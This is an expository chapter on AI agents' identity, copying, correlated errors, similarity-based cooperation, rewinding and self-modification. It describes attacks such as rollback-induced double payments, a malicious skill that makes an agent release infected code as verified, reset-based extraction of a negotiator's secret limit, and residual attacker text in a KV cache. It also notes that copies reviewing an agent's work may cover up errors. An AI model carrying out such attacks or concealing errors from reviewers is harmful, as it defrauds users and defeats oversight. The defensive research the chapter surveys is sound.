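"Pseudonym parties" can limit people to one account each by requiring everyone who wants a credential to turn up in person at the same time. An agent has no body, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that such proofs of personhood do not work for agents, which anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. It lists model fingerprints, statements from operators and deposits as possible replacements, but treats the problem as open. Two honest customers may use the same model, so a model fingerprint would not tell them apart, while operators can lie and deposits favour the rich.

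A marketplace could avoid the problem by giving each verified person one vote, however many agents that person runs. This restores the old guarantee but requires an authority to verify people, as Douceur's result would suggest. It also means that an agent can take part only as someone's representative.

### Which copy may sign

Suppose Alice's agent has a secret key that authorises it to sell her car, and somebody copies the agent along with the key. The two agents can now sell the car to different buyers, and both signatures are valid. A buyer can't identify the original by asking questions, because both agents have the same memories up to the moment of copying. Being the original may not matter, since Alice could have made the copy herself and authorised only the copy to sell.

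To make a key identify one agent, Alice has to prevent the copy from having it or using it.

**Keys held in hardware.** A security chip or a TEE can generate the secret key and sign with it without releasing it, so someone who copies the agent's files gets an agent that cannot sign. Phones and payment cards protect keys this way, and it is the only available method in wide use. It assumes that the key cannot be extracted from the hardware, which the attacks on server TEEs call into question. It also ties the key to a device rather than to an agent. If ten copies can send requests to the same chip, all ten can sign, unless the chip can also check which program sent a request and how many instances of that program are running.

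**One history on a blockchain.** Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose neural network is itself derived from its secret key. A fixed formula turns the key into the network's 416 weights. When the agent registers, it publishes a hash of the weights and a zero-knowledge proof that the weights and its public key come from the same secret key. Each later step works as follows:

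1. The agent computes its next state from its previous state and a new input.
2. It proves that it used the registered weights and started from the last state on record.
3. It signs the new state, and the blockchain records it as the only successor of the previous one.

Suzuki tested what happens when two valid steps start from the same state. The blockchain accepted the one that arrived first and rejected the other. It also rejected a step computed with different weights, so even the operator can't secretly replace the agent's neural network.

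This makes the agent's recorded history unique, but the agent can still be copied. Someone who steals the key can compute the same weights, run a second agent and submit the next step before the original does. Suzuki accepts this risk, and the design has no way to recover if it happens. The copies can also act freely outside the blockchain. If Alice's car can only be sold through the blockchain, the blockchain can prevent a second sale whether or not her agent is unique.

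The design is also far from practical for language models. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network whose currency has no value. Its weights are random and never trained, whereas a language model gets its abilities from training. An extension allows occasional changes to the weights, but these are also derived from the key.

**Keys that can sign only once.** Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry defined *one-shot signatures* in 2020. Anyone with a quantum computer can generate an ordinary public key and a secret key that is a quantum state. Signing a message uses up the secret key. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can produce a public key and valid signatures under it on two different messages. The attacker may generate the keys itself, so Alice's agent couldn't sign a second message by preparing two secret keys for the same public key in advance.

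The agent could include the public key for its next signature in each message it signs. Its signatures would then form a single chain, and a copy of its ordinary files could not start a second branch. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) explains that preventing a second branch without quantum physics would require some form of global agreement, such as a blockchain. With a quantum key, a buyer only has to check the signature against the public key.

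The 2020 proposal for one-shot signatures relied on a proof in an idealised setting. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) reported a fatal error in that proof in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*. They also gave the first construction with a proof outside an idealised setting. It assumes secure program obfuscation and the hardness of *learning with errors*, a mathematical problem on which some quantum-resistant encryption also relies.

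*A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) notes that this construction seems limited to signing one bit at a time, and presents a scheme with much shorter public keys. At a common security level of 128 bits, and ignoring constant factors, the public key shrinks from about 34 billion bits to about 270 million. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) shrinks the quantum key so that its number of qubits (quantum bits) grows only in proportion to the security level, but its proof again uses an idealised setting. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026) points out that some constructions also need a public random string that everyone trusts.

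Any of these schemes would require practical obfuscation and a quantum memory that preserves the key until the agent needs it. Even then, an agent could generate a second public key and start another chain, so one-shot signatures don't solve the Sybil problem. Somebody must still certify which public key belongs to Alice's agent.

### Five reviewers or one

Even if everyone knows how many agents there are and which are authorised, their opinions may not be independent. Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a piece of code is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

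10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. If the reviewers are copies that always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and four of the reviewers are useless. In an intermediate case, where they act as one on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 5.4% of the time.

Systems that have to keep working when some of their computers fail also rely on voting. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the standard requirements. Tolerating f computers that may behave in any way, even maliciously, takes 3f + 1 computers. If the faulty ones only crash, 2f + 1 are enough. A system of seven computers can therefore tolerate two malicious ones. But if all seven run copies of one agent, a message that deceives one copy will probably deceive all of them, which is more faults than the system can tolerate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*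 (2026) notes that such fault models typically count faulty machines and leave out errors that AI validators share because they have similar training data, prompts or sources.

### How correlated the errors are

Under a standard formula, N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. For example, ten voters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

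In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents, and averaging their answers typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. On any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the same wrong value, so averaging removed the scatter but not the shared error. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced their disagreement by 93% but also left the shared error unchanged, so their accuracy did not improve much.

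Using different models helps less than one might expect. The table compares panels from three studies, including *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

| Study | Panel | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
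| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

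A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right.

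Human errors are correlated too, though often less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program, and found the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 would have been expected if their failures were independent. Even so, letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting can therefore help even when failures are correlated, provided the voters don't all have the same faults.

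To judge how much evidence a group of agents provides, a system has to know where each agent got its information. Discounting similar answers isn't enough to correct for shared errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports may come from independent observations, while very different reports may all restate a single observation. For example, ten agents that have all read the same false news story may describe it in ten ways.

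### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The correlation that makes copies poor reviewers may help them cooperate. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself that has received the same information. Each knows that both will almost certainly take the same action, even though neither reads the other's code or simulates it.

Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. If the agent cooperates, its copy has almost certainly cooperated too, so the expected payoff is about 3 for cooperating and about 1 for defecting. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action only by its effects. The agent's choice has no effect on its copy's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, so this theory recommends defecting.

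Evidential theorists point out that twins who follow their advice end up richer. Causal theorists accept this, but reply that each cooperating twin still gave up 2, because it would have got 5 by defecting while its copy cooperated. Evidential theorists consider that 5 irrelevant, since exact copies never choose differently. The case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, also unsettled among philosophers, in which somebody has filled a box according to a prediction of the player's choice.

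### Cooperating with similar agents

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) avoid this dispute by asking what the agents' designers should do. Each designer submits a policy, a rule for choosing an action. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with random error. A designer who changes a policy also changes this number, and so affects how the other policy acts. Both decision theories can take this effect into account because it is causal.

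Suppose each policy cooperates if the number it receives is at most some threshold. This number is the difference between the two policies' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. If both designers choose a threshold of 1, neither number can exceed 1, so both policies cooperate and each player gets 3.

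If one designer lowers the threshold to 0.9, both policies receive a difference value of at least 0.1. The designer's own policy then defects 20% of the time, and the other policy defects 10% of the time. In this game, a player gets 3 when the other cooperates and an extra 1 for defecting, so the designer's expected payoff is 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9. This is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so the designer doesn't gain by lowering the threshold, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

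The measure has to suit the game, though. If exploiting a cooperator yields 5, a designer can get 3.125 by lowering the threshold to 0.75, so the equilibrium fails. Counting the difference between the thresholds twice would restore the equilibrium, because the other policy would then react more strongly.

The main theorem is a folk theorem, which states that for any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. A measure with two values, "similar" and "different", is enough. A single number can thus support the same cooperative outcomes as complete access to the other player's code, and similarity enlarges the set of achievable outcomes in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

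The theorem implies that somebody can design the measure to produce the outcome they want, including a very unequal one. A second theorem gives conditions under which the best equilibrium instead gives both players the same payoff. The game must be symmetric, and each player's payoff must be the sum of one amount for each player's action. The measure must treat both players alike, give its lowest values to exact copies, and provide little information when the policies are very different.

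Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. In all 26 runs where each network learned the best response to the other, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to respond as well as possible to random opponents. After this training, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they partly unlearned this when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff was a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

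The biggest practical limitation is that somebody has to measure the agents' similarity honestly, and the measurement has to cover the decision they are about to make. Two agents can agree on a million other questions while one of them has a hidden instruction to defect in this game. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

### How language models respond to similarity

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but it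 never cooperated at 100%.

Kundu and colleagues describe much of this behaviour with a simple model. An agent that considers switching from cooperation to defection assumes that its opponent will switch too with probability b, which represents how similar they are. With the usual payoffs, the expected payoff is 5 − 4b for defecting, as in joint simulation, and 3 for cooperating, so the agent keeps cooperating if b is at least 1/2. This is evidential reasoning, and a causal decision theorist would defect at any value of b. They cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

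The models relied too much on the score. When the researchers told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as meaningless, and even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An opponent could exploit this by supplying a false score. The models also overestimated similarity when they judged it themselves. On difficult exam questions, they rated each other as very similar after reading each other's reasoning, although their answers often differed.

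Exact copies will also be rarer than agents that run the same model. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are the same only if they share the model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may run the same model, but their instructions give them opposing goals.

Cooperation between similar agents can also harm other people. If a company uses a copy of an agent to review that agent's work, the copy may miss the errors the original missed, and it may have a reason to cover up the ones it notices.

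## Agents that can be rewound

Whoever hosts an agent can restore an earlier saved state, as Bob did to win the telephone coin toss, and the agent then remembers nothing that happened after the save. This is called *rewinding*, or *rollback*. It gives the host much the same power as forking, because restoring one state ten times is like starting ten copies from it. Unlike voluntary forgetting, rewinding doesn't need the owner's consent, and the agent may never find out.

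### A proof technique that works as an attack

Cryptographers have long used imaginary rewinding in proofs. Schnorr's identification protocol shows how it works. The protocol lets Alice's agent prove to Bob that it holds a secret key without disclosing the key. Real systems use enormous numbers, but small ones are enough to follow the steps.

The secret key is x = 7. The public key is the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23, which is 13. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 powers, so we calculate with exponents modulo 11.

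1. The agent picks a random number r, called a nonce, and sends R = 2^r modulo 23. Here r = 4, so R = 16.
2. Bob sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10, here 2.
3. The agent answers with s = r + cx modulo 11. Here 4 + 2 × 7 = 18, so s = 7.
4. Bob checks that 2^s equals R × 13^c modulo 23. Both are 13, so he accepts.

The answer doesn't give x away, because Bob doesn't know the nonce. But suppose the agent runs on Bob's server. He restores the state he saved just after the agent sent R, and this time sends the challenge 5. The nonce is still 4, so the agent answers 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. Bob now has two equations:

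7 = r + 2x and 6 = r + 5x (modulo 11).

Subtracting the first from the second gives 3x = −1, which is the same as 10 modulo 11. The only solution is x = 7, so Bob has the secret key.

The same calculation proves that the protocol is convincing. Anyone who could answer two challenges for the same R could work out x, so a cheat who doesn't know x can be prepared for at most one of the 11 challenges. The usual definition of knowing a secret relies on this kind of extraction. Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues point out in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* that every identification protocol based on this definition fails against an attacker who can reset the prover, because the attacker only has to run the extraction procedure.

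They were thinking mainly of smart cards. A thief may be unable to read a card's secret but can return the card to its initial state by cutting its power. They also warned that an attacker could crash a device to make it resume from an older state, and some attacks on AI agents now work this way.

Bob's attack requires the nonce to repeat. If he restores a state from before the agent chose its nonce, and the agent then gets a fresh random number, he learns nothing. But a snapshot of a whole machine may include the random number generator's state. Thomas Ristenpart and Scott Yilek showed in 2010 that a web server restored from such a snapshot could reuse random numbers and reveal its signing key.

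### Finding a seller's lowest price

Rewinding can also reveal information that an agent gives away a little at a time, such as its limit in a negotiation. In a hypothetical example, a seller's agent has instructions to accept any offer of at least $637 for a machine and to keep this limit secret. The buyer knows only that the limit is a whole number of dollars between 0 and 1,000. The buyer hosts the negotiation and resets the agent to its first message after every answer.

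| Offer | Answer | Limit must be between |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | No | 501 and 1,000 |
| $750 | Yes | 501 and 750 |
| $625 | No | 626 and 750 |
| $688 | Yes | 626 and 688 |
| $657 | Yes | 626 and 657 |
| $641 | Yes | 626 and 641 |
| $633 | No | 634 and 641 |
| $637 | Yes | 634 and 637 |
| $635 | No | 636 and 637 |
| $636 | No | 637 |

Ten offers are always enough, because each answer roughly halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The buyer then resets the agent once more, offers $637 and gets the machine. Without resets, the buyer would have paid $750, because the first accepted offer would have closed the deal. A buyer who started low and raised the offer a little at a time would have given the seller a chance to notice and hold out for more.

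A language model may apply its limit less consistently, but this can make things worse. Suppose the agent mistakenly accepts a price below its limit in 2% of negotiations. A buyer with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of seeing this mistake at least once, and can keep the attempt in which it happens. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of rollback in agent systems, calls this *retry amplification*. In the paper's example, an agent checks new software with a random selection of tests and finds a defect. After a crash and a rollback, it chooses tests again, and the new selection misses the defect.

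Nobody seems to have tried the price search on language models, although researchers often give models the kind of instructions it exploits. The negotiators in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) have a secret limit and may accept only offers within it. The benchmark also forbids buyers from lowering their offers, which would block the search in a negotiation without resets, but a reset erases the earlier offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) prompts negotiators to accept offers that beat their limit. A model that reliably follows either set of instructions would be vulnerable to the search.

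### Proofs that survive resets

*Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) examines whether a prover can convince a verifier that a statement is true, without revealing anything else, when the verifier can reset the prover at will and make it reuse the same random numbers. None of the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time was secure against such resets.

One of these proofs concerns a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The prover knows how to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. To prove this, the prover swaps the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. The verifier picks a line, and the prover opens the commitments for its two ends. The verifier sees two different colours, which reveal nothing about the rest of the network because the swap was random. They repeat this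 with a new swap each time until the verifier is convinced. But a verifier who resets the prover gets the same swap every time, and can inspect one line after another to learn the whole colouring.

The solution is to make the prover's random numbers depend on what the verifier is going to ask:

1. The verifier commits to its questions.
2. The prover puts this commitment through a *pseudorandom function*, a rule with a secret key whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It uses the output in place of fresh random numbers.
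3. The verifier opens its commitment, and the prover answers the questions.

If the verifier resets the prover and sends the same commitment, it can only ask the same questions and get the same answers. If it sends a different commitment, the prover uses effectively new random numbers, so the verifier can't combine answers from the two conversations. The prover doesn't need to remember earlier conversations or generate new randomness. The verifier can still refuse to open its commitment, which makes the full security proof more complicated.

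Bellare and colleagues use this method to repair protocols like Schnorr's. Suppose Bob commits to the challenge 2, and the function gives the nonce 4. The agent answers 7, as before. To use the challenge 5 instead, Bob has to send a new commitment. The function might then give the nonce 1, and the agent would answer 1 + 5 × 7 = 36, or 3 modulo 11. Bob has two equations with three unknowns, the two nonces and x, so he can't solve for x.

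They also describe a simpler protocol, in which the agent identifies itself by signing a random message from Bob. The signature scheme must always produce the same signature for the same message and must not depend on earlier signatures. Resetting the agent then only gets Bob signatures on more messages, which the standard definition of a secure signature already allows for. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, similarly avoids repeated nonces by computing each nonce from a secret and the message.

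Canetti and colleagues proved that every statement with an efficiently checkable proof also has a resettable zero-knowledge proof. Their construction assumes that recovering an exponent such as x from the public key is hard when the numbers are large, and it uses more messages as the size of the problem grows. A second version uses a fixed number of messages, but it needs a stronger assumption, and verifiers must register public keys in advance.

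Sometimes the verifier is the one on a hostile server. If Bob can reset Alice's agent while it checks his proof, he can learn its challenge before he sends R. If the challenge will be 2, for example, he can choose the answer 5 and work backwards to R = 4. The check succeeds because 2⁵ and 4 × 13² are both 9 modulo 23, even though Bob never knew x.

*Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) studies proofs that stay convincing even if the prover can rewind the verifier. It is difficult to prove that these are also zero-knowledge, because the usual method relies on a simulator that rewinds the verifier, and a cheating prover could now do the same. Barak and colleagues showed that a simulator with only black-box access to the verifier works only for problems that the verifier could have solved efficiently without a proof. For other problems,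 the simulator has to use the verifier's code.

*Resolving the Simultaneous Resettability Conjecture and a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Strategy* (Deng, Goyal and Sahai, 2009) showed how to build proofs that stay secure when each side can reset the other. *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions* (Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues) later did this with a much weaker assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

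### What resets will always reveal

Goyal and Sahai, in *Resettably Secure Computation*, extended these methods from proofs to any efficient computation on two parties' private inputs, where one party can reset the other. They also covered larger groups in which an attacker can reset everyone, as long as most parties are honest. *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols* gives a construction that works without an honest majority.

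These results use a weaker standard of security than usual. They still compare the protocol with an ideal trusted party, but the attacker can now reset that party too and try again with a different input. Goyal and Sahai therefore warn that the setting is unsuitable for tasks such as finding out which of two people is richer without disclosing their wealth. The price negotiation is the same kind of comparison. Even if a trusted party compared each offer with the limit, ten attempts would reveal that the limit is $637.

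Making the seller's random numbers depend on the offer doesn't prevent this, because the answers themselves reveal the limit. It would prevent retry amplification, since the same offer would always get the same answer. But if the seller is a language model, its answer would have to depend only on the price, or the buyer could get another try by rewording the offer.

A resettable agent can safely do tasks that its owner would let the other side repeat any number of times. Goyal and Sahai give the example of a device that signs messages without seeing them, as long as the messages meet some condition. Resets might reveal the signing key in an ordinary protocol, but in theirs an attacker gets only more signatures on permitted messages. Similarly, a seller's agent that quotes a fixed price of $700 and rejects anything lower reveals only that price, but it can't bargain. An owner who wants the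 agent to answer only one question has to prevent resets or use something like a one-time program.

Resets also defeat any proof of knowledge whose secret can be extracted just by resetting the prover, since a host who can reset the agent can do the same. Goyal and Sahai note that Barak and colleagues built resettable proofs of knowledge, in which extracting the secret also requires the prover's code, so resets alone don't reveal it. An agent on an untrusted server can prove its identity with one of these proofs, a repaired version of a protocol like Schnorr's, or a suitable signature.

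### Payments that happen twice

Attackers don't need any of this mathematics to attack today's agents. An *agent framework* is software that connects a language model to tools and manages its work. Many frameworks regularly save checkpoints so an agent can resume after a crash or a user can undo a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent, but not the bank, the mail server or anything else it has already used.

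Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how a payee called Bob can exploit this:

1. A user tells an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the money.
2. The agent contacts a service that confirms receipts. Bob controls the service, and it sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent.
3. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment.
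4. The agent, which doesn't remember paying, makes up a new reference number and sends another $500.

Banks and other services normally prevent duplicates by recording each request's reference number and carrying out only one request per number. This works for ordinary software that resends exactly the same request when it retries. But a language model writes the request again, and may change the reference number or the wording. Even if the model always chooses the most probable token, rounding differences in hosted models can change the request. The bank also can't block a second $500 payment to Bob just because it looks like a duplicate, since the user might owe him $1,000.

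Zheng and colleagues tested this with the programming agent Claude Code, running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without one. Bob could repeat the attack to collect more payments, and each would look legitimate in the bank's records.

A dishonest employee can also use rollback to reuse an approval. The employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager approves this with a single-use digital token. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. This worked in both of the researchers' trials when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

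These experiments are small and use one model and simulated services, but the problem is common. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once.

### When memory and files no longer match

A checkpoint may also restore only part of an agent's state. Wu and colleagues show how this can lead an agent to release malware. Their example uses Hermes, an agent that saves a project's files before editing them. The agent follows a *skill*, a file of instructions, that an attacker has written:

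1. The agent removes malicious code from a project. Hermes has saved the infected files first.
2. The agent runs a security check on the cleaned files, and they pass.
3. The skill sends the agent to look for a file that doesn't exist, which interrupts the release. It recommends a rollback, and the user agrees.
4. Hermes restores the infected files, but the agent still has the result of the check. It releases the infected project as verified.

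Nobody has forged anything. The check was genuine, but it applied to different files.

In a second attack, on the programming agent Cline, a user restores the task history to a point where the agent was about to set up mail forwarding for a test mailbox. The mail service has since switched to the user's real mailbox, so the agent forwards the real mail. A third attack, on the framework LangGraph, produces two payments from one approval, much like Bob's attack.

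Wu and colleagues then ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored a random checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs. The table shows how often each problem occurred.

| Problem after the rollback | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked part of the agent's state | 67.2% |
| Repeating the work gave a different result | 67.7% |
| Saved parts of the state contradicted each other | 28.2% |
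| The outside world had changed | 11.4% |
| The agent had no record of an outside action | 2.3% |

The last figure is low mainly because few of the tasks involved lasting actions on outside services. The higher figures include many ordinary faults, because the researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome. These figures therefore don't mean that two-thirds of rollbacks are open to attack. However, when the researchers picked 30 of the problems and built an attack on each with a malicious skill, all 30 attacks worked.

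The first and third problems never occurred with E2B, which saves an isolated computer's files and memory together. Complete snapshots therefore prevent mismatches inside the machine, but E2B still had problems with the outside world and with repeated work.

Rollback can also fail to remove the effects of text the agent has read. A language model's *KV cache* stores intermediate results for that text so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) studies agents that read an attacker's text while exploring an option and then abandon that option. The agent framework deletes the text from the conversation, but if it keeps the cache to save time, the deleted text can still influence what the agent does later, such as whom it sends a message to.

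### Defences

The right defence depends on who rewinds the agent. The host is the attacker in the Schnorr and price examples, but in Bob's payment attack an outsider exploits an honest host's recovery system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. It also describes rollback as a new target for attacks.

| Defence | What it prevents | Evidence |
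|---|---|---|
| Counter that only increases | Restoring an old state | Researchers have built it for ordinary programs |
| Outside record of used approvals | Using an approval twice | Zheng and colleagues tested it on a small scale |
| Reference number fixed in advance | Repeating a payment | Common in ordinary software; Wu and colleagues recommend it but did not test it |
| Replay-or-fork rule | Both kinds of repetition after a restore | Zheng and colleagues propose it but have not built it |

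**Counters.** Secure hardware can keep a counter that never goes down. A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) raises the counter at each step and saves the new value with its state. When the program restarts, it rejects any saved state whose value doesn't match the counter. Memoir (2011) and ROTE (2017) are systems of this kind. In ROTE, several machines keep track of each other's counters.

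This could stop a hostile host from resetting the seller's agent, but it would also stop an honest user from undoing a mistake. It is also hard to combine with language models. If a crash interrupts a step, the program has to repeat it, and Zheng and colleagues note that existing protection for TEEs relies on the repeated step giving the same result. A model may give a different answer, so the host could keep causing crashes until it got an answer that suited it. The hardware also has to withstand attacks such as DDRop.

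A service that keeps its own list of used approvals doesn't have to trust the agent's memory, but this works only if the list itself isn't rewound. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token became valid again after somebody restored the database from a snapshot.

A list of approvals doesn't stop a repeated payment if the bank never sees the approval. To solve this, the approval service can issue a reference number with each approval, and the bank can accept only those numbers, once each. A restored agent then can't get around the check by making up a new number.

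An agent can recover incorrectly from a failure whether it records an action before or after taking it. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and caused a failure between the action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 93.8% of cases when the agent acted first, because it could repeat an action it had already taken, and in 96.9% when it recorded first, because it could skip an action it had never taken. They recommend mechanisms that tie the action and the record together, such as transactions, in which either both take effect or neither does.

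**Replay or fork.** Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After the agent is rewound, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the program returns the bank's original reply without paying again. If the request has a different purpose, such as paying somebody else, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The program also warns the agent about approvals already used. The model compares requests by meaning, so a new reference number wouldn't disguise a repeated payment, but an attacker might find wording that misleads the model.

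**Keeping the history.** *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, presents a system in which rewinding an agent never deletes its history. The system records each rewind as a new entry in a log that the agent can't edit. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't undo anything that has already left the machine, or guarantee that an outside service acts only once.

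Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, go further by recording how to reverse each supported change to an outside service. For example, their system can restore a database row that an agent has deleted. It adds at most 3% to the time a task takes. They tested how well it helps agents recover from mistakes, but did not test it against attackers. Some actions, such as sending somebody a confidential document, cannot be reversed.

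An agent can also benefit from knowing that it has been rewound. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent and its surroundings to an earlier point but lets the agent keep information from its previous attempts, so it can avoid repeating a mistake. The seller's agent could use such a memory to notice that it had already answered nine offers and refuse to answer a tenth. This would work only if the memory were stored where the buyer couldn't erase it and the agent checked it before every answer.

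## Agents that modify themselves

Besides being restored to a saved state, an agent with access to its own files can change itself by editing its code or instructions, adding tools or training its weights further. It can rewrite its dispositions at will, which the human-party model rules out. This lets it make promises a person could not, but it also means any inspection of the agent may soon be out of date.

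### Changing a goal to keep a promise

In the game between the supplier and the buyer, the supplier gets 2 because the buyer expects the cheap grade and places a small order. It would get 3 if it could bind itself to the good grade. An AI agent acting as the supplier could do this by deleting its ability to order cheap materials, or by changing its goal so that delivering the good grade is worth an extra 1.5 to it. With a large order, the good grade is then worth 4.5 to the agent and the cheap grade 4. With a small order, the values are 2.5 and 2. The agent now prefers the good grade in both cases, so a buyer who knows this places a large order. Measured by its original goal, the agent gets 3 instead of 2.

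An agent that has only removed an option still wants what the option offered, and may look for another way to get it, such as hiring a subcontractor who uses cheap materials. An agent that has changed its goal has no reason to do this. But it is much easier to check that an option is missing than to check a goal in the weights of a language model.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome depends on which new goal the agent chooses. If it comes to value the other player's payoff as much as its own, it cooperates whatever the other does, and an unmodified opponent defects, getting 5 and leaving it with 0. The agent could instead subtract 3 from its own payoff whenever it defects against a cooperator. Against a cooperator, defecting is then worth 2 to it and cooperating 3, but against a defector, defecting is still worth 1 and cooperating 0. This agent still defects against an unmodified opponent,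 so it loses nothing by changing. If both players make the change and can see that the other has made it, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium even though they play only once, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

Changing one's own goal therefore enlarges the set of achievable outcomes. People sometimes cooperate because they would feel guilty about exploiting somebody, but they can't install that feeling for a particular deal or prove that they have it. An agent's counterpart would have to verify three things:

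1. The change happened. The program that is running has the new goal and acts on it.
2. Nobody can reverse it. The agent may no longer want its old goal back, but its owner may, and could edit the agent, retrain it or restore an earlier save.
3. No unmodified copy can act in its place. A copy from before the change has the old goal, the same memories and perhaps the same keys.

An owner can't prove that no old copy of an agent exists, but the counterpart can accept old copies as long as they can't sign the contract, spend the money or ship the goods. The counterpart therefore needs to know which version of the agent has the authority to act.

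### Inspections that go out of date

Programmers have long known about the gap between *time of check* and *time of use*, in which the thing checked can change. The agent Hermes, for example, checked clean files and then released infected ones. Self-modification creates the same gap when somebody checks the agent itself. A customer might inspect an agent on Monday, and the agent might add a tool on Tuesday before acting for the customer on Wednesday. Remote attestation doesn't close the gap if it describes the software only at launch, and a simulation shows only what the simulated version would have done.

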